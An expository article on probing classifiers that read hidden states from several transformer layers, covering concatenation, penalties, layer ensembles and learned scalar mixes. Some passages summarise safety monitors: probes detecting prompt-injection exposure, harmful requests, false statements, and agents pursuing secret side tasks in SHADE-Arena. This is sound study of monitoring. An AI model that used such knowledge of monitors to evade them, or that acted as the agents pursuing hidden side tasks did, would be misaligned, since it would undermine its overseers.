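# Combining hidden states from many layers in probing classifiers

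## What a probe reads and why several layers might help

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or whether the network is about to give a wrong answer. The larger network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so the probe bases its predictions on what the network has already computed.

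Most probes read just one layer of a deep network. A probe can also read several layers by concatenating their activations, taking a learned weighted sum of them, or starting with one layer and adding others one at a time. Some researchers combine layers to improve predictions, and others do it to find where in the network a piece of information sits, which is much harder.

### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

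A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. If $h_\ell$ is the vector the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$, then

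$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of attention and $m_\ell$ the output of the feed-forward network. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. Layer 0 is the embedding, in the numbering of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, so the hidden state at layer 0 carries nothing about the surrounding words. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Counting layer 0, that gives a probe 33 vectors per token, or about 135,000 numbers.

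Unrolling the equation shows that each hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add, information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons cancel earlier information, perhaps to free up room.

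The sum also makes neighbouring hidden states similar, since they differ only by what one layer added. The difference can be very small near the top of the stack. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the stream. The 33 vectors are therefore far from independent, which limits how much we should expect to gain from combining them.

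### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up as two functions. The frozen model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and the probe $g$ maps that representation to a property $z$. The commonest choice for $g$ is linear. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the probability of "yes". Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gave to the right label. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*,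 point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

On Gaperon such a probe would have 4,097 adjustable numbers. With fewer training examples than that, it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A score on the training examples is therefore nearly meaningless, so researchers test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows a typical procedure, training one probe per layer on 80% of the examples and scoring it on the other 20%.

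Closely related examples should not be split between a probe's training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used hidden states from a model's written reasoning as examples, and many came from the same chain of reasoning. Such states are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put near-copies of the test examples in the training set. The paper instead divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

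Three scoring measures are common. Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that have the property) and recall (the share of cases with the property that the probe flags). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random case with the property above a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

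The choice between accuracy and AUROC matters when one answer is rare. The probe in that reasoning study predicted whether copying a hidden state into a run where the model had to answer immediately would correct an otherwise wrong answer. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of states did. The researchers reported AUROC, which would be 0.5 for a probe that always predicted "no", even though its accuracy would be 83%.

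Even a clean held-out score measures performance only on data of the same kind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect malicious requests. One probe, on the model Gemma-3-4b-it, scored 99.6% on held-out examples from its own dataset but 29.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, so it had not learned to recognise harmfulness in general.

### Why one layer may not be enough

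By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a network's later layers contain no information that was absent from the input. They can, however, make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them. In their experiments on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, as the network lost information but made the rest easier to read.

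In a transformer, the inequality applies to the hidden states of all tokens taken together. A single token's hidden state can lose information from one layer to the next, but it can also gain information from other tokens through attention.

One reason to combine layers is that different properties may be easier to read from different layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that judged the truth of simple statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, and reports that middle layers did best for small models of this kind. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) tested a more superficial property, the source named in a user's query, and found that the first layers did better than the middle ones, presumably because the name appeared in the text. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues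 (2019) ran seventeen linguistic tasks and found that the best transformer layer varied with the task, though it was usually near the middle. A task that draws on two properties best read from different layers might well benefit from combining those layers.

The other reason is that later layers may make earlier information harder to read. The best evidence comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which trained probes at every layer of 25 language models, across six languages. One probe predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and another predicted its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for "walked"). Inflection stayed readable throughout, with linear probes above 0.9 accuracy at most depths in every language except Turkish. Lexeme accuracy started high and fell in later layers, most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

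Li and Subramani caution that the lexeme task is harder because there are far more lexemes than inflections. That would explain a lower score, but it is less clear how it alone could explain a score that drops from layer to layer on the same task. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in Llama models. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, information about the current and previous tokens fades rapidly in the early layers, so a probe that reads only a late layer may not have access to it.

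An invented example shows how much a probe could gain from combining two layers. Suppose a probe must decide, from the hidden state at the verb, whether a sentence describes a past event. In half of the sentences, the verb's ending is enough to tell. In the other half, the verb is "put", which looks the same in both tenses, so only the earlier words help. In this model, layer 2 holds the verb's form but not the context, while layer 14 holds the context but no longer the ending. A positive score means "past", a negative score means "not past", and zero means the probe has no evidence either way.

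| Sentence | Past? | Score from layer 2 | Score from layer 14 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She walked home | yes | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| She walks home | no | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Yesterday they put the keys away | yes | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| These days they put the keys away | no | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With 25 sentences of each type, a probe on either layer alone classifies 50 correctly and performs at chance on the other 50, for an expected accuracy of 75% (and an AUROC of 0.875). A probe that adds the two scores classifies all 100 correctly. But if both layers carried information about the same 50 sentences, the sum would still be at chance on the other 50, and expected accuracy would stay at 75%.

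Real layers fall somewhere between these cases, and neighbouring ones are probably close to the second. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used linear probes to detect when a model had encountered instructions planted in outside material. The mean AUROC was 0.964 for probes on one layer and 0.956 for probes on three adjacent layers joined together.

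### Two purposes and four claims

For someone who only wants good predictions, comparing scores on the right held-out data is enough. If a probe that reads three layers scores worse than one that reads a single layer, the single-layer probe is the better choice. They don't need to know why it scores better, or whether the model itself uses the information the probe found.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) say in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that they aim to predict, not to reverse-engineer the model. They ran more than 54,000 probes on nine language models, reading each layer at several internal points as well as at its output. A good fixed choice was the normalisation step just before the feed-forward network, 60% of the way through the model's layers, which beat the final layer's output by 2.44 percentage points on average. Normalisation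 only rescales what is already in the residual stream, so it cannot have added information, but it evidently made the information easier for a linear probe to use. The result is therefore weak evidence that anything important happens at that step, even though it is a good reason to put a probe there.

Finding where information sits is the other purpose, and it covers several different claims. Someone who says that a property is "at layer 12" may mean that

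- a probe can decode the property at layer 12;
- a probe can decode it more easily at layer 12 than at other layers;
- the property first becomes decodable at layer 12;
- the model uses the property at layer 12.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Beating a suitable baseline on held-out data is enough to show that a probe can decode a property. Chance is usually too low a baseline because, as Belinkov notes, probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

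To show that one layer is easier to decode than another, researchers need to use the same kind of probe and the same examples at every layer, and check what the probe is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same probe on those labels. They subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of the network's success could have come from memorising words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer has higher accuracy but the second has higher selectivity.

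Showing where a property first becomes decodable requires a score for every layer below that point, including layer 0, and a threshold for what counts as decodable. The best-scoring layer may come later than the first layer that meets the threshold. For example, the 94% score for truth at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B doesn't rule out a score of 90% at layer 8. In Li and Subramani's models, inflection was decodable almost from the first layer, regardless of where its score peaked.

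A probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't measure the model's own output, so it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, which changes the hidden state while the model runs. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a case where probing and intervention gave different results. In Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe on a single vision–language direction picked out a broad region from layer 0 to layer 15. Changing the hidden state along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's scores had not distinguished layer 5 from its neighbours.

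## Concatenating layers and averaging single-layer probes

The most direct way to let a probe read several layers is to join their hidden states end to end into one long vector. On this concatenated vector, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer has its own block of weights $w_\ell$, with one weight for every number in the hidden state, and all the layers share a single offset $b$. Training fits the blocks together, so the best weights for layer 14 may depend on what the probe can already get from layer 13.

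For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the probe has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, compared with 4,096 for one layer. (Layer 0 would add another 4,096.) Running the probe still takes little compute, because each weight requires only one multiplication and one addition per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defences against attempts to extract dangerous information from a chatbot, reports about 377,000 operations per token for 46 layers of this width. That is several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier would need. Fitting so many weights to a limited number of labelled examples is harder.

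### Overfitting and how to limit it

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained most of their probes on roughly 470 to 600 examples. With so few examples, even a single-layer probe can fit its training labels perfectly. Concatenating layers adds many more ways to fit them, most of which depend on coincidences in the training set.

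The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by minimising

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is an L2 penalty. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller, which makes it harder for the probe to bend itself around a few odd examples. They chose $\alpha$ on a development set, meaning labelled examples that they used neither to fit the probe nor to report its final score.

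The same $\alpha$ restrains a concatenated probe less than a single-layer one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all $L$ layers held exactly the same vector. To apply the weights $w$ to that vector, the concatenated probe could give each layer $w/L$, and the penalty would come to

$$\alpha \cdot L \cdot \left\lVert \frac{w}{L} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha}{L} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If 32 concatenated layers were identical, the penalty would be 32 times weaker than on a single-layer probe that makes the same predictions. Real layers differ, but neighbouring ones are similar enough that a penalty tuned for one layer will probably be too weak for all 32 together.

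If the numbers in one layer are much larger than in the others, the probe can use that layer with small weights, so the penalty favours it even if it is no more informative. To prevent this, Bakker and Louizos standardise their inputs by subtracting each number's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation.

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. An L2 penalty pulls less on a weight as it shrinks, but an L1 penalty's pull stays constant, so many weights end at exactly zero. Wang and colleagues used this to find out how few hidden-state values a grammaticality probe needs. They trained on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on damaged copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They joined the hidden states from all layers and strengthened the L1 penalty until only 0.01% to 0.5% of the weights were nonzero. Then they trained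 a new L2 probe on the remaining values.

Even the smallest subset, of about ten numbers, worked well on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Random subsets of the same size also carried a usable signal, though they fell further behind as the subsets shrank. The signal is evidently spread widely, as we would expect if each layer mostly passes on what it received. The experiment doesn't show that joining layers improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a single layer, chosen on the development set, for their main results.

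Another option is to shorten the input before fitting the probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined hidden states from three token positions, rather than several layers, and used PCA to reduce the joined vector from 10,752 numbers to 128. This kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. PCA ignores the labels, so it could discard a direction that varies little but predicts the property well.

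Bakker and Louizos instead shorten the input by measuring the angles between an example's concatenated vector and those of 300 fixed examples, called anchors (600 for their safety data). The probe takes only these angles as input, however many layers the model has. They did this mainly so that a probe trained on one model would work on another, but the method also reduces the risk of overfitting.

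### Why the weights are hard to interpret

It is tempting to treat the size of the block $w_\ell$ as a measure of how much layer $\ell$ matters. Correlated layers make this unsafe. If layers 13 and 14 held the same vector $h$, their joint contribution would be

$$w_{13} \cdot h + w_{14} \cdot h = (w_{13} + w_{14}) \cdot h$$

so only the sum of the two blocks would affect the prediction. An L2 penalty would split the weight evenly between the layers. An L1 penalty would be the same for an even split as for giving everything to one layer, so with layers that are nearly the same, small accidents in the data can decide which one keeps its weights. A list of the layers that survive an L1 penalty is therefore a poor map of where the information is.

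A layer can even get large weights when it holds no information about the property. In an invented example, one number in the hidden state at layer 13 is +1 or −1 for a reason unrelated to the property. Layer 14 adds 1 to that number if the text has the property and subtracts 1 if it doesn't.

| Property? | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 14 minus layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| yes | −1 | 0 | +1 |
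| no | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| no | −1 | −2 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a probe on layer 13 performs at chance. A probe on layer 14 has an expected accuracy of 75%, because it has to guess whenever the number is zero. A probe on both layers can classify every case correctly by subtracting layer 13 from layer 14. Its weights on the two layers are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so layer 13 looks just as important as layer 14, even though the probe uses layer 13 only to remove the unrelated value from layer 14.

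Subtracting neighbouring hidden states isolates what one layer added to the residual stream. Comparing a probe's accuracy with and without a layer is a better measure of what that layer contributes than the size of the probe's weights on it.

### Averaging one probe per layer

A layer ensemble avoids the large joint fit. Researchers train a separate probe on each layer and average the outputs. Call the value that a probe computes before applying $\sigma$ its logit. If the probe on layer $\ell$ has the logit $v_\ell \cdot h_\ell + c_\ell$, then the average over all layers is

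$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (v_\ell \cdot h_\ell + c_\ell) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{v_\ell}{L} \cdot h_\ell + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell$$

This is again a linear function of the concatenated vector, with $v_\ell / L$ as the block for layer $\ell$. A concatenated probe could have arrived at the same weights. The ensemble differs only in how it gets them, because each $v_\ell$ minimises the error of its own layer without regard to the others. (A scalar mix is more restricted still: it learns one number per layer and applies the same probe weights to the sum.)

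Fitting a separate probe to each layer has practical advantages. For the 32-layer model, it means training 32 probes with 4,097 parameters each instead of one probe with 131,073. No single probe can fit a coincidental pattern across several layers. Averaging also cancels some mistakes if the probes make different ones, although probes on neighbouring layers probably share many. Because each probe has its own score, researchers can drop a weak layer without retraining the rest.

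However, an ensemble can't learn useful combinations of features from different layers. In the example above, the probe on layer 13 learns nothing useful, so its weight goes to zero and the ensemble depends entirely on layer 14. It stays at 75%, while the concatenated probe reaches 100%. An ensemble also counts the same evidence more than once when it appears in several layers. If ten neighbouring layers carry the same misleading clue and one other layer carries the right one, a plain average will tend to favour the misleading clue.

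Some ensembles average probabilities instead of logits. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) does this with probes that detect statements a model believes to be false. Averaging probabilities limits how far one very confident layer can outweigh the others, but the combined probe is no longer exactly linear. Suppose one layer has a logit of +10 and three have −2. The average logit is +1, which means "yes", but the average probability is about 0.34, which means "no".

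### What a fair comparison requires

Almost any method of combining layers will beat a badly chosen single layer, so the comparison is fair only if the single layer is chosen well. Scoring every layer on the test set and reporting the highest score favors the single layer instead, because that score is partly luck and overstates how well the layer would do on new data.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) indicates the size of this effect. The researchers probed twelve layers per model, divided the words into three groups, and for each group used the layer that had done best on the other two. Taking the peak layer instead would have raised the average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Many of the reported differences between probing one layer and probing several are smaller than two percentage points.

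One solution is to fix the layer in advance, which works well if good layers sit at similar depths in different models. Odonnat and colleagues found the best depth at around 70% for Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so their fixed choice of 60% was a compromise. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports a far wider spread for detecting planted instructions, with the best layer at 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. The paper identified these best layers on the test data, and it recommends choosing the layer on a separate calibration set before using a probe in practice.

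Choosing the layer on development data is safer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with cross-validation inside the training set. At each of 32 layers, the researchers repeatedly trained a simple probe on four fifths of the training data and scored it on the remaining fifth. They chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, then tested their final probes on entirely different datasets.

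Both methods also need their own tuning. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* compared single-layer probes with probes on three adjacent layers at four depths, and the mean AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.956 when the layers were joined. This is weak evidence against joining layers, because both kinds of probe used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, although one had three times as many inputs. In a separate test on single-layer probes, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 lowered the mean AUROC from 0.969 to 0.919, a drop six times as large. The best three-layer probe also nearly matched the best single-layer probe (0.971 against 0.972), and most of the difference in means came from a poorer worst case (0.921 against 0.948).

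One important strength of that comparison is that the attacks, tasks and agent instructions in its test data were all absent from training. A probe with more weights can more easily learn the quirks of one dataset, so a concatenated probe could do better on ordinary held-out data but worse on data from a new source.

### All layers against one layer

The cleanest comparison so far is by Bakker and Louizos. They used six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from three datasets, each in a two-option and a four-option version. They trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answered. One probe used a single layer at 0.8 of the model's depth. The other used all layers concatenated, and they trained it with three strengths of L2 penalty. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the models and three runs.

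| Dataset | One layer | All layers, same penalty | All layers, 10 times the penalty | All layers, 100 times the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
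| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

The all-layer probe scored lower than the single-layer probe on four of the six datasets when both had the same penalty. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the all-layer probe scored higher on all six, but only by 0.001 to 0.008. This result fits the argument that a concatenated probe needs a stronger penalty. It is weak evidence that the extra layers helped, because the single-layer probe was tested only with the weakest penalty and might also have improved with a stronger one.

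The single layer may also have had a slight advantage. Bakker and Louizos say they fixed its depth of 0.8 beforehand, but the charts they cite as the basis for it show test scores at every depth, which could have influenced the choice. The all-layer probe was clearly better than probes on shallow layers. For a linear probe, joining all layers therefore looks like a reasonable way to avoid choosing one, with little or no loss of accuracy.

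Their safety data gave a similar result. Here the probe predicted whether a separate safety model, Llama Guard, would label a response unsafe. On prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the probe scored 0.965 with the single layer and 0.961 with all layers. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.886 and 0.892.

Concatenating the layers lowered the AUROC of a small neural network probe with 64 hidden units from 0.925 to 0.847 on BeaverTails and from 0.835 to 0.729 on Toxic-chat. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the first layer of such a probe has about 8.4 million weights when it takes all 32 layers as input, compared with 262,000 for one layer, and there were only 600 training examples. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, but they did not test this.

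When predicting, 128 tokens into a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, an ordinary probe on one layer scored 0.779, their anchored probe on one layer scored 0.816, and their anchored probe on all layers scored 0.818. Nearly all of the improvement came from the anchors, but without the single-layer anchored result, it could easily have been attributed to combining layers.

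The same held when the training and test datasets differed. Anchored probes trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat scored 0.702 whether they used one layer or all layers. With the datasets swapped, they scored 0.856 with one layer and 0.855 with all.

The result was different when the model itself changed. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts, froze them, and then fine-tuned the underlying model to refuse more requests. In one of these tests, on Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell by an average of 0.130 for anchored probes on single layers, but by only 0.003 for an anchored probe on six joined layers. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same kind of update lowered AUROC by 0.068 and 0.033 respectively. Perhaps fine-tuning disturbs some layers more than others, and a probe that reads several is less affected by the worst ones. However, the single-layer figures are averages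 over six layers, so a well-chosen layer might have lost less.

### Larger gains from several layers

Two other papers report clearer benefits. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) compares a multi-layer probe with single-layer probes at various depths for detecting a model's false statements. The multi-layer probe beat the best single-layer probe by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points across the models tested. Since the comparison was with the best layer, a poor choice of layer can't explain the gain.

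The paper attributes the higher score from combining layers to complementary information, with syntax in early layers, facts in the middle and preparation for output in late ones. That may be right, but the higher score doesn't establish it, because combining several noisy readings of the same information can also raise accuracy.

The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer, and it performed worse as the researchers gave it fewer layers. Its task was to detect harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, which may partly explain why their result differs from Bakker and Louizos's. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can hide a difference that matters at a very strict one. All the attacks came from fixed collections, so the result does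 not show whether extra layers help against an attacker who adapts to the probe.

### Attention across layers

A concatenated linear probe applies the same weights to every input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a probe that can weight the layers differently for each input, so it could rely on an early layer for one answer and a late layer for another. A learned projection first shortens each layer's hidden state. A small transformer with one or two layers then processes the shortened vectors as a sequence, in layer order, and mixes them through attention. It collects the result in one extra vector, which goes to a linear classifier.

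Hollinsworth and colleagues compared this kind of probe with layer ensembles on a much larger scale. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts, with equal numbers of honest and false statements, and read the same six layers in every case, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two of their four probes were ensembles, one of linear probes and one of small neural networks, and both read only one token. The other two read the six layers jointly, across all the tokens in the last exchange between user and assistant:

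- The covariance probe joins the six layers at each token, shortens the result to 64 numbers, and classifies the text by the average of those numbers and the way they vary together.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

For a model of width 4,096, the linear ensemble has 24,582 adjustable numbers and the axial probe has about 7.3 million.

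The hardest test used data very different from the training data. AI agents worked on ordinary tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments, and some agents also had a secret side task. The probes had to flag the steps that served the secret task. Excluding the smallest model in each family, the four probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on every model except Kimi K3. On that model, both joint probes scored 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the ensemble of neural networks and 0.89 for the linear ensemble.

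Poor tuning may account for part of that gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B. When they repeated the search on Kimi K3, the original settings for the neural-network ensemble ranked sixth of 32, and the best ones raised its validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear ensemble already had the best of the 16 settings they tried, but these included the highest learning rate tested, and its error was still falling at that rate, so it may also have had room to improve.

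The joint probes' advantage also depended on the task. They consistently beat the ensembles at detecting when a model had abandoned its own answer to follow a hint. For false statements about politically sensitive subjects, all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

Where the joint probes did better, the extra layers may not be the reason, because these probes also use many more tokens than the ensembles. None of the four probes uses only one layer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more layers from the effect of more tokens. Adding an axial probe that attends across tokens but uses only one layer would separate them.

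## Learned weighted sums of layers

A scalar mix gives each layer one learned weight and takes the weighted sum of the hidden states, so the probe's input is still a single vector of ordinary width. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word. ELMo produces three vectors of 1,024 numbers for each word. The first, which corresponds to layer 0, depends only on the word's spelling. The other two come from the recurrent layers and also depend on the rest of the sentence.

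Peters and colleagues froze ELMo and fed a learned weighted sum of its layers into other networks, which they trained for tasks such as question answering. Most of those networks were far larger than a probe, but a probe can use the same formula.

### The formula

For each layer, training learns a raw number $r_\ell$. A softmax turns these into mixing weights $s_\ell$, which are all positive and sum to one:

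$$s_\ell = \frac{e^{r_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}, \qquad h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell$$

The scale factor $\gamma$, also learned, multiplies the weighted sum. The mixing weights depend only on the differences between the layers' raw numbers. If one layer's raw number is higher than another's by 1, its mixing weight is about 2.72 times as large.

Here is an invented example with three layers and hidden states of only two numbers:

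| Layer | Raw number | Mixing weight | Hidden state | Weight × hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.6 | (1, 3) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) |

The last column adds up to (1, 2.6). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the mix is (0.5, 1.3).

Peters and colleagues found that they needed the scale factor $\gamma$ because ELMo's vectors and those inside the task networks had different distributions. When they used only the top layer and left out $\gamma$, one task network scored well below a version without ELMo, and training failed completely on another. A linear probe doesn't need $\gamma$, since its own weights can set the scale. Including $\gamma$ can do harm if the probe has an L2 penalty, because training can avoid the penalty by making the weights tiny and $\gamma$ large.

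Layer normalisation and an L2 penalty on the layer weights are optional additions. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each hidden state so that its values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without it, a layer with large values can dominate the sum even if its mixing weight is modest. The L2 penalty, with strength $\lambda$, is smallest when all layers count equally, so it pulls the mix towards a plain average. In ELMo, $\lambda = 1$ gave almost exactly that average, while $\lambda = 0.001$ let the weights vary.

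### How the mix relates to concatenation

Suppose a linear probe with weights $v$ and offset $b$ reads the mix. Its logit is

$$v \cdot \left(\gamma \sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell\right) + b = \sum_\ell (\gamma s_\ell v) \cdot h_\ell + b$$

The right-hand side is a concatenated probe whose block for layer $\ell$ is $w_\ell = \gamma s_\ell v$, so every block is a multiple of $v$. In the example above, a probe with $v = (3, -1)$ and no offset outputs $3 \times 0.5 - 1.3 = 0.2$ on the mix. The equivalent concatenated probe has the blocks (0.3, −0.1), (0.9, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.1). Their contributions are 0.6, 0 and −0.4, which also add to 0.2.

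*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe on a learned weighted sum of hidden states from different layers to predict whether a model drew an answer from its own parameters. It trains the mixing weights and the probe's weights together.

The restriction greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 32 layers of width 4,096, the probe has 4,129 parameters without $\gamma$ (4,096 weights, 32 raw numbers and an offset), compared with 131,073 for the concatenated probe. The L2 penalty on the probe's weights also keeps its usual strength. If all 32 layers held the same vector, their mix would be that vector, and the probe would behave like a single-layer probe with the same penalty. However, the training problem is no longer convex, because the mixing weights multiply the probe's weights, so different starting points can lead to different solutions.

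Sharing $v$ across layers is a real limitation when two layers encode useful things in different directions. Suppose that layer 2 encodes a verb's ending along a direction $u$, and layer 14 encodes the context along another direction $t$. A probe on the mix can set $v = u + t$ and pick up both. But it then also picks up whatever layer 2 happens to hold along $t$ and whatever layer 14 holds along $u$, which may be noise. A concatenated probe can use $u$ for layer 2 and $t$ for layer 14. The problem is probably milder in networks with a residual stream, where a direction that one layer writes to tends to persist in the layers above. (ELMo has a residual connection between its two recurrent layers too.)

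The mix also can't subtract one layer from another. In the earlier example, a concatenated probe classified every case correctly by subtracting layer 13 from layer 14. A scalar mix of the two layers with positive weights gets at most 75% of the cases right, no better than layer 14 alone. Giving any weight to layer 13 lowers the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.75.

Han, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *M3Former*, prove a more general version of this. Let $\Delta_k = h_k - h_{k-1}$ be what layer $k$ added to the residual stream, with $\Delta_0 = h_0$. Then

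$$\sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell = \sum_k b_k \Delta_k, \qquad b_k = s_k + s_{k+1} + \dots + s_L$$

Every later hidden state still contains what layer $k$ added, so the total weight on that addition is the sum of the mixing weights from layer $k$ upwards. With mixing weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the embedding has a total weight of 1, the first layer's addition has 0.8, and the second layer's has 0.2. These totals never rise with depth, because the mixing weights can't be negative. A scalar mix can therefore reduce the contribution of later layers, but it can't isolate what one middle layer added, which would take a weight of +1 on that layer's hidden state and −1 on the one below.

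Signed weights that need not sum to one remove the restriction. Han and colleagues built language models in which each block takes as input its own signed mixes of all earlier hidden states, and training produced negative weights. In the last block of one model, some of the weights on the embedding were as low as −0.80. These mixes are part of the model itself, so the result doesn't show that a probe would gain from negative weights, but that would be easy to test.

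### What ELMo gained from mixing

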